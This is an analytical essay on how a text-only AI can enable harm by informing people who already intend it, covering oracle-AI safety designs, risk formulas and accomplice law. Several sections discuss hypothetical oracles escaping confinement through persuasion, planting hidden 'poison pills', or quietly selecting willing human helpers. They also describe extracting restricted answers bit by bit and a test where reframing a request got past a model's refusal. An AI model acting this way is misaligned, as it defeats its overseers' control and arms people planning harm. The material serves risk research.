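# How a text-only AI can cause harm by informing people who already intend it, without persuading anyone

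## Two ways in which text alone can lead to harm

A text-only system is an AI that can affect the world only through the text people read from it. It has no tools, no robot body and no access to anyone's accounts. It can still lead to harm by changing what a reader wants to do, or by helping a reader do what they already want to do.

Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a man writes to a chatbot about a quarrel with his brother over an inheritance. Over several evenings, the chatbot's replies portray the brother as a thief and present setting fire to his workshop as a fair way to get even. The man had never considered arson before these conversations, but after them he sets the fire. In the second, a woman who decided weeks ago to burn down a competitor's warehouse asks a chatbot how the building's type of fire alarm works and when it fails. The chatbot answers correctly,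 without encouraging or discouraging arson, and she uses the information to burn down the warehouse.

There would have been no arsonist in the brother's case without the conversation, whereas the answer in the warehouse case only made someone who already intended arson better equipped to commit it.

### The terms

From here on, persuading means producing text that changes a reader's goals or their decision to act. Informing means producing text that makes a reader better able to reach a goal they already have. Reinforcing falls between the two and means producing text that strengthens a goal the reader holds weakly or with doubts. A willing actor, like the woman with the warehouse, is a reader who intends harm before the AI produces anything relevant.

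Research on AI persuasion often defines persuasion differently. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) counts as persuasive any output likely to convince people to "shape, reinforce, or change" their behaviours, beliefs or preferences. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) keeps this distinction and describes persuasion as influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour.

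Those definitions suit the study of influence, but they don't clearly separate the two fires, because the woman's beliefs also changed when she learned about alarms. Truth doesn't separate the cases either, since the brother may really have taken the money, and a true statement can persuade someone to commit a crime as well as a false one can. The distinction that matters here is between changing what a reader wants and changing what a reader can do. The same text may do both, for different people. A fraudster who asks for a convincing email gets help with an existing plan, and the email then persuades the victim.

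In AI safety writing, an oracle is a powerful AI that can only answer questions. Writers on oracles have mostly worried about answers that steer the reader, often because they had in mind a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI's help, whatever the AI's own aims. The overview *Risk Areas* distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. It lists mistakes separately, such as bad advice to someone who means well, and these fall outside both persuading and informing as defined above.

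An AI can cause harm by informing people even if nothing is wrong with it. An oracle that is truthful, obedient and has no aims of its own could still tell someone who already intends to burn down a warehouse how to do it.

### Counting willing readers

A simple product makes the two routes comparable. Let N be the number of people who read a system's answers, w the share of them who are willing to commit some particular harmful act, and p the chance that a willing reader succeeds. Then

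Expected harmful acts = N × w × p

Persuading raises w. Informing raises p.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has 10 million readers a year, one in a million of them is willing to cause harm, and each willing reader has a 1% chance of succeeding. That makes ten willing readers and 0.1 expected harmful acts a year, or one a decade on average.

| Effect of the text (invented numbers) | w | p | Expected acts a year |
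|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.1 |
| Persuading doubles w | 2 in a million | 1% | 0.2 |
| Informing doubles p | 1 in a million | 2% | 0.2 |
| Both | 2 in a million | 2% | 0.4 |

Defence analysts have long written threat as capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula to a 1958 paper on Cold War disarmament by J. David Singer, who wrote perceived threat as estimated capability times estimated intent. The perceived threat is therefore zero if either estimate is zero.

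*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a much fuller model of the same form to estimate the danger from lone attackers. It multiplies the number of people with the relevant education and money by their rates of technical and operational success, the share who would try in a given year, and further factors for how far an outbreak spreads and how many people die. The share who would try, w, is between 0.01 and 0.3 per million people a year, depending on their training. It is far larger for more common crimes: Righetti cites an American homicide rate of 5 to 8 per 100,000 people a year, or 50 to 80 per million. Because w depends on the act, no single value describes "bad actors" in general.

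Now the claim that text can harm only by persuading can be put exactly. Write w₀ and p₀ for the values without the system, and w₁ and p₁ for the values with it. The acts that the system adds are N × (w₁p₁ − w₀p₀), and this splits into three pieces:

- N × (w₁ − w₀) × p₀, from persuading alone
- N × w₀ × (p₁ − p₀), from informing alone
- N × (w₁ − w₀) × (p₁ − p₀), from newly willing readers who also get help

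In the example each piece comes to 0.1, so doing both adds 0.3 rather than 0.2. If a system persuades nobody, w₁ equals w₀ and only the informing piece remains. As long as the system has readers, that piece is zero only if no reader was willing to begin with (w₀ is zero) or answers never improve a willing reader's chances (p₁ equals p₀). Anyone who holds that a text-only system is harmless so long as it persuades nobody is therefore assuming one of these two things.

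Each assumption is reasonable in some settings. If only five vetted researchers may question an oracle, and one person in a million is willing to cause harm, the expected number of willing readers is five millionths, which can safely be treated as zero. With 10 million readers, the expected number is ten. The assumption that no reader is willing can therefore be sound while a machine is kept in a guarded laboratory and plainly false once the same machine is a public product.

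Persuading has a higher upper limit than informing. Informing can only help people who are already willing, so in the example it can't produce more than ten acts a year, even if it raises p from 1% to 100%. If text made one reader in a thousand willing, there would be 10,000 willing readers and, with p still at 1%, 100 acts. The formula doesn't show whether text can do this, which is a question for experiments on persuasion.

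### Where the model is too simple

People are more willing to attempt something they expect to succeed at, so an answer that makes success look easier can raise w as well as p. In a scenario where AI teaches laboratory skills, Righetti doubles the share of science graduates who would try from 0.03 to 0.06 per million, reasoning that people who know an AI improves their odds may be more willing to try. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, similarly ask the experts who estimate numbers of attackers to consider AI "enticing less sophisticated malicious actors".

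The interaction can be large. In Righetti's model, raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths under 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to one per million leaves them under 33,000. Raising both brings expected deaths above 100,000 a year. These numbers rest on a good deal of judgement, and the willingness estimates alone span orders of magnitude. But because the model multiplies the two factors, raising both would add more deaths than the two separate increases combined, even with quite different inputs.

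People decide whether to try based on the chance of success they expect, which may differ from their actual chance. A confident but wrong answer could therefore raise w while leaving p unchanged, or even lowering it.

Information can also make people more willing to do harm without containing any instructions. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the damage that true information can do. It includes the "enemy hazard", in which an enemy gains strength by learning something, and this is nearly what "informing" means here. But it also includes the "attention hazard", in which pointing to a potent idea adds to the risk even though the idea is already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary must search through a vast number of possible ways to do harm, and a pointer shortens the search.

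A message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaida's leader, wrote in April 1999 seems to describe a real instance. *Revisiting al Qaida's Anthrax Program*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, quotes his statement that al-Qaida became aware of germ weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing the worry that they were easy to make. It would be odd to call this persuasion in the ordinary sense, because the people who issued the warnings wanted the opposite result and al-Qaida was already prepared to kill. The warnings barely changed its willingness to kill, but they raised its willingness to use a germ weapon. The same text can therefore count as informing or as persuading depending on how narrowly one describes the act, so any claim about either has to specify the act first.

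The model divides readers into willing and unwilling, but many people are neither. For example, someone might daydream about hurting a colleague, mention it half-jokingly, and get replies agreeing that the colleague deserves it. One fix is to give each reader a degree of willingness between 0 and 1 and let w be the average, so that reinforcing raises w a little at a time. Reinforcing can also raise p. Righetti includes a separate factor for perseverance, because an attacker who keeps trying after failures is more likely to succeed, and notes that AI might increase motivation. Encouraging someone who has already decided could then matter mainly by keeping them from giving up.

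The formula also leaves out how often each willing person tries and how much damage each success does. Murray and colleagues treat both as separate factors, alongside the number of actors and the probability of success. A companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes "efficacy uplift", a better chance that an attack works, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack bigger and better defended victims. A fraudster who drafts letters ten times as fast can do more harm even if each letter is no more convincing. In the study's estimates for nine attack scenarios, no single factor stood out as the main source of uplift. Here, p stands loosely for everything that help can improve once a person is willing.

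### Better than a library?

The informing term in the sum contains the difference p₁ − p₀, whose size depends on what p₀ includes. The woman with the warehouse might have found the alarm's manual online. If the manual would have helped her just as much, the chatbot's answer did not add to the danger, even if the answer looks harmful.

This difference is called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI's help than with other available sources. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, defines it as a "counterfactual increase in user capability" over public tools alone. Its comparison group therefore gets the internet and an ordinary search engine. The study also distinguishes between help with making a new plan and help with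 improving an existing one, which is useful here because someone who already intends harm may well have part of a plan.

One developer's safety framework uses the same comparison, setting its threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) fairly criticizes the framework for never specifying how much uplift is material.

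The best-known doubt about informing concerns the size of the uplift. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, observe that information on making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts for a would-be bioterrorist are getting materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the result. On this view w₀ may well be above zero, but answers hardly change p. This is the right objection to raise, because it leaves the logic of informing intact and makes the dispute one about measurement. How much answers change p may differ from one act to another and from one year's systems to the next.

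The objection is weaker where it relies only on the information already being public. Information scattered across many sources, some of it wrong, is of little use to a person who cannot tell which parts matter. Gupta and colleagues are concerned that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn this scattered information into a plan.

The comparison with "other available sources" also depends on the choice of baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring the marginal risk of releasing a model against existing models as well as older technology. Murray and colleagues instead start from a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. These baselines can give very different results. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that five models appear in succession and each raises p by a fifth over the one before. Each increase is modest, but together they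 multiply p by about two and a half. A developer deciding on a single release has reason to use the smaller figure, but measuring how text-only AI as a whole has changed the risk requires the larger one.

### Advising and acting

Unlike a text-only system, an AI agent carries out steps itself, such as running programs, sending messages and moving money. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a cyberattack in which AI scans social media profiles, writes a deceptive email, takes over an account, extracts data and hides the traces. A text-only system could describe each of these steps, but a person would still have to carry them out, limited by their own patience, equipment and nerve.

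This limits how much advice can help. Suppose success requires knowing how to do it and getting the materials without anyone noticing, and the chance of each without help is 10%. The overall chance of success, p, is then 1%. Advice that raises the first chance to 50% raises p to 5%, and even perfect advice on that step alone raises p only to 10%, because the second step is as hard as before. Advice can help with the second step too, but someone still has to carry it out. An AI agent can do that itself, at least where the whole act happens on computers, though it would make less difference to a physical act such as burning a warehouse.

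Code is harder to classify, because a text-only system can write a working program, and a reader who copies and runs it contributes little beyond the decision to do so. The system is still text-only, since nothing happens until that person acts. If someone connects its output directly to a computer, so that programs run before anyone has read them, the system becomes an agent. A break-in by such an agent is poor evidence about the harm an AI can cause by informing people, because nobody had to understand the text or be able to use it.

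## What writers on question-answering AI said about misuse

Writers on question-answering AIs, or oracles, noticed early that someone could use a truthful oracle to do harm. Most mentioned this in a sentence, then turned to what worried them more, an oracle that manipulates its owners. Several of their proposed safeguards would make it hard for a scheming oracle to achieve its goals, but few would hinder a reader who already intends harm and asks for help.

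### The AI-box games

In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of powerful AI, kept hearing that such a system would be safe if it were sealed in hardware and could only exchange text with its programmers. Yudkowsky replied that it would talk them into releasing it. He offered a game to people who couldn't imagine giving in. One person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper with the sole power to release it, and they chat by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper would receive ten dollars for keeping the AI in during the first game, in March 2002, and twenty dollars in the second, that July.

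*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on keeping AI boxed, reports that Yudkowsky won three of five AI box games playing the AI. In a later game, the gatekeeper who wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* also gave in. Players normally keep the conversation secret, so outsiders can't judge which arguments worked or whether they would work on anyone else. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

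The rules of Yudkowsky's AI-box games leave out harm by informing. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release it. Accepting a complex blueprint for a manufacturing device doesn't count, even though a real AI could obviously use it to get loose. Yudkowsky also played only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. In the N × w × p model, the games start with w at zero and test whether talk can raise it.

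Yudkowsky wrote in a mailing-list post that the AI-box games were meant to refute people who thought nothing could convince them against their will. A win for the AI is some evidence that text can persuade an unwilling reader, but it is not evidence about readers who were willing from the start. Yudkowsky also suggested a variant in which the AI can win by tricking the gatekeeper into accepting a "Trojan Horse gift", but the gatekeeper still means well. A game about misuse would need a gatekeeper who already wants to do harm, such as one who asks for a plan to rob a bank, so the AI would have nobody to convince.

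### Misuse as an aside

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is the most detailed early study of oracles. Its introduction acknowledges that owners might use an oracle destructively, but only in a subordinate clause. The third section adds that an oracle can be just as powerful when its creators direct it, which is a large concession for a paper about whether confinement makes AI safe.

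The introduction to the companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, follows the same pattern. It grants that owners could use oracles "in selfish or destructive ways" and that some answers might be dangerous in themselves, but concludes that oracles "do not themselves pose a risk". The next sentence questions this conclusion, but the doubts that follow are about the oracle itself, which might trick its keepers, win them over, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares turn it off.

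Yudkowsky had come closer to the problem in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). The essay mainly argues that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think and which answer to pick, so building a safe one is hardly easier than building any other kind of safe AI. But Yudkowsky also worries about people who wield powers they could never have invented, as politicians already do with nuclear weapons, and doubts that using superhuman abilities for ordinary human strategies would end well. A reader commented below the essay that even a friendly oracle could wreak havoc if someone asked it how to take over the world and got an answer that worked.

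Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explicitly warns about misuse. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group post about the chapter on oracles, summarizes page 148 as saying that an oracle "might be misused, even if it works as intended". Bostrom mainly has the operator in mind. An oracle could give whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everyone else, and nothing ensures that this person would use it for the common good. This differs from misuse by unknown members of the public, who each gain much less from an answer but are far more numerous.

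Many of these arguments took place on the forum LessWrong. In *The Friendly AI Game*, a thread active there in March 2011, a participant imagined a villain who asks how to destroy the world and follows the answer. Under the reading-group post, the science writer Clay Farris Naff pointed out that domineering people are common and that one of them might end up in charge of the oracle. Naff saw this as a reason to prefer an AI with some independence, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command. This early argument for refusals conflicts with the usual advice to give an oracle as little independence as possible.

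These writers did consider misuse, but they treated it as secondary. That was understandable, because if an oracle could outwit everyone who spoke to it, its owner's intentions would hardly matter. They also pictured a machine with only a few keepers. Because misuse came second, the designs that followed dealt with the oracle's motives but took for granted the motives of whoever read its answers.

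### The proposed controls, tested on a willing reader

The woman with the warehouse is a simple test case because she needs only a correct answer about its fire alarm. A control passes if it would keep that answer from her or make it less useful.

Boxing, which means physically confining the machine, is the most basic precaution. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a machine with no moving parts under its control, kept in a cage that blocks radio signals and buried in a concrete bunker surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. These measures limit the machine's influence to its answers. Someone who already intends harm wants only an answer, though the bunker would probably keep them from getting in to ask. Boxing can therefore reduce misuse by reducing the number of people who can read the answers, but that benefit disappears if the owners connect the machine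 to a public website.

Resetting the oracle to its original state after each run prevents it from carrying a long plan from one conversation to the next. A user who intends harm can still keep her own plan between conversations by writing it in a notebook.

The paper suggests limiting an oracle's answers to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so that winning someone over would take much longer. A LessWrong commenter, spenser n, described how a bad actor could get around this limit by asking about each bit of a program for taking over the world, starting with "Is the first bit 1?"

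A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, so a text of n bits takes n questions. A 2,000-character page, stored at 8 bits per character, is 16,000 bits. Reading it out at ten seconds a question takes about 44 hours, though a script could ask much faster. Allowing "undetermined" as a third answer raises the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per answer, which cuts the number of questions to about 10,100.

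If the oracle is reset between questions, each answer might refer to a different page. The reader can avoid this by asking about a text that only one page can match, such as the shortest correct set of instructions, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short.

Few readers would need a whole page. Twenty yes/no answers are enough to pick one possibility out of about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If the woman has narrowed the alarm down to eight models, she needs only three answers. Short answers therefore protect least against the people who already know the most, who are also the most likely to succeed.

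spenser n concluded that the constraints "add no real benefit to safety", which goes too far. If each reader may ask only twenty yes/no questions, no reader can take away more than twenty bits, although accomplices can pool theirs. Anyone watching would also notice a long series of questions about successive bits. But it's the cap and the watching that deter her, and a yes/no format without them only slows her down.

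#### The counterfactual oracle

The two most carefully worked-out designs come from Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assume the worst about the machine: it is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. It works like this:

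1. Someone asks for a quantity F that will become known later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces a prediction, o.
3. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" takes place. Nobody sees the prediction. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
4. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the prediction.

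The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer was erased before anyone read it and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule that gives the highest expected score to honest predictions, such as −(F − o)². The oracle gets no reward for influencing a reader, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Its best choice is the expected value of F given that nobody sees the answer.

That last condition can make published predictions wrong, as Armstrong and O'Rourke showed with a small neural network trained to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their set-up, publishing a prediction changes the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the network publishes a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased but not when they were published, because it had learned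 to predict what profits would be without them.

None of this makes the oracle withhold answers from criminals. Suppose a robber asks how many guards will be on duty at a depot on Friday night. The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the prediction is most reliable when the reader keeps it secret, as a robber would want to. The design does offer some accidental protection, because an automatic system must be able to check the answer. A question about whether a medical treatment or a method of poisoning works is therefore useful only if someone actually tries it when the answer is erased. That rules out many requests for instructions, but not the forecasts that someone planning a crime might want.

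#### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design restricts the answers themselves. The people in charge list the permitted outputs, each of which they believe could not lead to the oracle's release. For general answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The oracle must care only about the reward for its next answer, or it might spread a dangerous message over several answers that each look harmless.

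The same worry limits the use of two oracles at once. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Unless they can check the first half before asking for the second, each oracle could supply half of a message that persuades them to release both oracles.

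A list of answers that has been checked only for anything that could free the machine can still be useful to an arsonist. The name of a fire alarm, for example, would pass that check. When an answer is split between oracles, a willing reader can also put the halves together on purpose, even if the oracles don't collude.

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* distinguishes a "data hazard", which lies in specific details such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an "idea hazard", which lies in a general idea that a capable person can develop without further help. Limiting each answer to a few bits keeps the whole sequence out of any one answer, but it does little to contain an idea hazard, because a reader who supplies a list of thirty-two approaches needs only 5 bits to learn which is the most promising.

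How easily a low-bandwidth oracle can be misused depends largely on who writes its list of possible answers. If honest owners let the public choose only among share tips, the oracle is very hard to misuse for violence. The protection in that case comes from limiting the subjects the system may discuss, so it would work equally well with long answers. If the owner is the one who intends harm, the list does not prevent misuse, because the owner can choose what goes on it.

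### Accurate answers help whoever is asking

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues for preferring oracles to AI that acts by itself. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and neo-Nazis would all want an autonomous AI to have different values, and spelling out any of these sets of values would be extremely hard. But they would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately, so the paper concludes that "the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant" to a safe oracle.

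This is a good engineering argument, but what makes such an oracle easier to build also leaves it open to misuse. Its builders never have to specify whom it should help, so an oracle that is safe by this definition gives a neo-Nazi the same quality of help as anyone else. If they want it to refuse some people or requests, they have to specify which, and they then face part of the difficulty they had avoided. That part may be small, since refusing to help with mass murder takes much less moral theory than running a society.

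*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the general form of this difficulty the "bad principal problem". If the person an AI is aligned with wants to misuse it, better alignment makes the AI more harmful. An oracle's honesty similarly protects a well-meaning owner from manipulation but gives a malicious owner reason to trust that its instructions will work.

Several proposed checks on lying oracles would also make any reader more confident in the answers, including a reader who is planning a crime. One check is to test a thousand randomly chosen answers after the oracle has given them. Another is to put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, in the hope that they won't tell the same lie.

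Someone extracting a program bit by bit needs very accurate answers. Suppose the program has 16,000 bits and any wrong bit breaks it. If each answer is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting a working copy on the first try is about one in nine million. At 99.99% accuracy the chance is about 20%, and at 99.999% it is about 85%. This example is extreme, since ordinary written instructions tolerate mistakes much better, but greater accuracy also helps any plan that depends on getting details right.

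#### Can an answer help only the right people?

An oracle might escape the dilemma if it could phrase its answers so that they were useful only to people with good intentions. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) examined when this is possible in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. In a small test at the start of the paper, they told Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, and it declined. When they said instead that they expected a coworker to do this to them and wanted to be prepared, it listed the tactics, which someone who intended to use them could also get by asking this way.

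Their main theorem concerns a contest between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both have limited computing power, and an AI without that limit gives advice. The theorem shows that three conditions can't all hold:

- The AI always tells the defender enough to work out the best defence.
- In at least one contest, the attacker does not learn enough to work out the best attack.
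- The AI can't tell the two apart, so both can read the same advice.

The proof relies on the fact that, in such contests, an attacker who knows the best defence can find the best attack by solving a set of linear equations, even though finding it from scratch can be very hard. So if the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender, advice that fully equips the defender also equips the attacker.

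In a simpler example from the paper, an attacker and a defender look for a treasure that is equally likely to be in either of two places. If both choose the right place, they share it. Without advice, each can expect half the treasure. If the AI tells only the defender where it is, the attacker still guesses right half the time, and the defender's expected share rises to three quarters. If the AI tells both, each can again expect half.

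The theorem rules out only *maximal* help. In another of the paper's examples, the AI announces some facts and withholds others, which raises the defender's expected payoff from a half to three quarters even though the attacker hears every announcement. The proofs also assume that every contest is a pure conflict, whereas most questions people ask an oracle have no victim. Still, the theorem shows that clever wording can't fully solve the problem if the system has no information about who is asking.

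Accuracy can also lower w. Some people overestimate their chances, and they may give up if an honest oracle tells them that their plan is likely to fail. But an oracle that explains why a plan would fail also shows them what to fix.

### Two readings of "it must persuade"

Some writers mention only persuasion as the way a text-only system becomes dangerous. In *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, webinar slides from November 2023, Häggström responds to the objection that an AI has to affect the physical world and "not just write stuff in text windows" to be dangerous. Häggström replies that an AI without robots can use humans, and writes, "The key capability to exploit that asset is social manipulation." In the essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky says the standard reply to boxing an AI is that a superintelligence "will simply persuade you to let it out", but adds that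 it might do something more creative.

*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses an AI that would talk to politicians and do nothing else. It argues that the danger would come from superhuman persuasion and from the general intelligence such persuasion would require. The LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI* similarly says that the machine would be safe only if its goals were fully compatible with human ones.

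"It must persuade" can mean that a misaligned text-only system has to persuade someone to get what it wants, or that all harm from a text-only system happens through persuasion. The writers just quoted were defending something like the first claim against people who doubted that a machine could take over the world by talking. In that argument, the machine is the one with the plan. A reader who sees the sentence on its own could easily take it to mean the second claim.

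The second claim is false, as the warehouse case shows. Counting every change of belief as persuasion could save it, since the chatbot would then "persuade" the woman that the alarm is of a certain type. But the claim would no longer be reassuring, because a system that persuaded nobody in this sense would teach its readers nothing new.

The first claim is much better but still not quite right, because a misaligned system could deceive people about means while leaving their goals alone. For example, an engineer who wants a cheaper battery and builds one from the oracle's drawings may also be building something else without knowing it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* mentions both persuasion and this possibility, which it describes as technology with undetectable "poison pills".

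Another objection is that a misaligned system with enough readers wouldn't need to convert anyone, because it could look for people who already shared its aims. Suppose one person in 100 million (an invented figure) would gladly help an AI escape if they knew how. A panel of ten gatekeepers would almost certainly include no such person, but a billion users would include about ten. The system could exploit this without memory or coordination between conversations. It would need only a fixed tendency to give fuller and better help to people whose plans happened to serve its aims, and each of those conversations would look like ordinary informing.

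The strength of this objection depends partly on whether the reader's goal overlaps with the system's. A man who wants to burn down his brother's workshop, for example, would not help a system trying to gain computing power. Some apparent volunteers will be testers. Real ones may be incompetent or lose interest, and the system would then have to encourage them, which at least reinforces their intentions. Persuasion therefore remains very useful to a misaligned system with many readers, though it isn't strictly necessary. A test that looks only for attempts to change people's minds could miss a system that selects its helpers.

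*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would not pursue goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. If it worked as planned, it would not scheme to persuade people or to select people already willing to cause harm.

The abstract of Bengio and colleagues' paper on Scientist AI lists "misuse by malicious actors" among the risks of unchecked AI agency. A criminal can do more with an AI that carries out the crime, but removing the AI's agency prevents only that kind of misuse. An AI that explains data and answers questions well would still be a nearly ideal source of information for someone planning harm, unless something blocked the question or the answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail on other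 AI systems. Its ability to predict consequences might also let it screen the questions it receives, though someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

### From a few gatekeepers to a billion users

The early writers could treat readers who already intended harm as a side issue partly because they imagined few readers of any kind. That changed when companies began to sell question-answering systems to the public. Quillette (2024) classes ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, as an oracle in Bostrom's sense. A year after the launch, OpenAI let people link customized versions to actions, so those versions were no longer only oracles.

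The table gives the expected number of willing readers, N × w, among ten gatekeepers and among a billion users. The two lower rates are the ends of Righetti's range for biological attacks, and the highest is the low end of the American homicide rate. The same rates apply to gatekeepers and users, with no reduction for vetting.

| Willing people per million, per year | Expected among 10 gatekeepers | Expected among 1 billion users |
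|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000001 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.000003 | 300 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 50,000 |

The chance that at least one of N readers is willing is 1 − (1 − w)ᴺ. It reaches 50% at about 69 million readers for the lowest rate, and at about 2.3 million for a rate of 0.3 per million. A popular product easily exceeds both numbers. Righetti's rates and the figures for a billion users are rough, but the columns differ by a factor of 100 million, which no plausible correction to w would eliminate.

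Counting the people who might misuse a system understates the danger from gatekeepers in one way. One gatekeeper willing to misuse the system could matter more than many members of the public with a weaker product, because the gatekeeper would have long, private access to the strongest system available. As Naff's comment suggests, people who want power may also seek out the job.

#### The apocalyptic residual

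In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that human motives vary so widely that some small fraction of people would choose almost any destructive act, and a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". In a thought experiment, he imagines a discovery that lets anyone make a nuclear weapon from everyday materials. The residual has presumably always existed, but the discovery would enable it to cause a catastrophe. A textbook from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, draws the similar conclusion about AI that if many people have access to a catastrophically harmful tool, it might take only one of them to devastate society.

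Nobody has measured how many people would kill everyone, and the number may be tiny. Homicide rates are a poor guide to it because most murderers want to kill a particular person. If one person in 10 billion each year were willing to commit some civilization-ending act, a billion users would include about one such person every ten years.

A second objection is that people who want to destroy the world may be much worse than average at long, careful projects. This is hard to see in the thought experiment because the weapon is easy to make. The expected number of disasters depends on p among people willing to cause one. If ten such people each have a one in 10,000 chance of success per year, the expected rate is one success in a thousand years. This objection is stronger than the first, but it weakens as answers improve, at least for people who fail because they lack knowledge.

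Critics also dislike the remedy Bostrom considers, which includes enough surveillance to catch almost anyone preparing such an act. One can reject that remedy and still accept the premise, since whether a few very dangerous people exist doesn't depend on what governments should do about them.

Finally, a billion users include many who would use the same answers to prevent attacks, such as doctors, engineers and the warehouse's own security staff. Whether their gains outweigh the attackers' depends on the act. Learning a fire alarm's weaknesses helps an owner who can replace it, but learning how a poison works may come too late to help a victim. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that giving the system some information about who is asking would partly address the problem. They note that developers have begun to restrict their strongest models, at least initially, to approved users. While the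 restriction lasts, it reduces N towards the few gatekeepers the early writers had imagined.

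## How the law separates encouraging a crime from helping with one

Courts have long dealt with people whose only part in a crime was to talk. Some persuaded another person to commit it, and others explained how to commit it to someone who had already decided to. American federal law covers both, punishing anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" an offence as if that person had committed it.

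### Influence, assistance and cause

The criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish gave an influential account of accomplices in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985). On his account, a person becomes an accomplice either by influencing someone's decision to commit a crime or by assisting the person who commits it. Influence includes persuading someone to commit the crime and reinforcing their decision to do so. Assistance includes giving information as well as physical help, such as lending a gun.

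Kadish also explained why the law needs a separate category for accomplices instead of treating them as having caused the crime. Capps (2020), in *Accomplice Liability*, illustrates the reason with a stolen wallet. If Peter programs a drone to take the wallet, Peter is the thief. If Alice pays Peter to take it, Peter still chooses freely whether to steal. Most lawyers hold that such a choice breaks the chain of causation, so Alice did not legally cause the theft and can be liable for it only as Peter's accomplice.

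This reasoning applies to both encouraging and helping, but at different points. Someone who encourages a crime influences the offender's decision to commit it, but Kadish held that free decisions can be influenced and not caused. Help may not affect that decision, and it does harm only if the offender freely chooses to use it.

A court can hardly prove that someone would not have made the same choice without any influence, since people always could have, so the standard is low. Girgis (2013), in *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability*, quotes Kadish's formula that the help or influence need only be something that "could have contributed" to the crime. In an 1894 Alabama ruling that Girgis also quotes, help with a killing counted if it deprived the victim of "a single chance of life", even if nobody could show that the victim would have taken that chance. Help that has no effect may not count.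 In an example from the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #22* (2018), a man who opens a window for an intruder is not an accomplice if the intruder doesn't know about it and comes in by the door.

Dyson's *The Contribution of Complicity* explains that in English law, help or encouragement must contribute significantly to a crime, though the crime might have happened anyway. Someone who "procures" an offence must have brought it about, so that it would not have happened otherwise. Kadish's *Reckless Complicity* (1997) describes a procuring charge against a woman who secretly put vodka in a man's tonic water so that he would stay the night. He drove home before she could tell him. She had not persuaded him to drive drunk or helped him do something he intended. Her case is closer to that of the engineer who builds a hidden device from an oracle's drawings.

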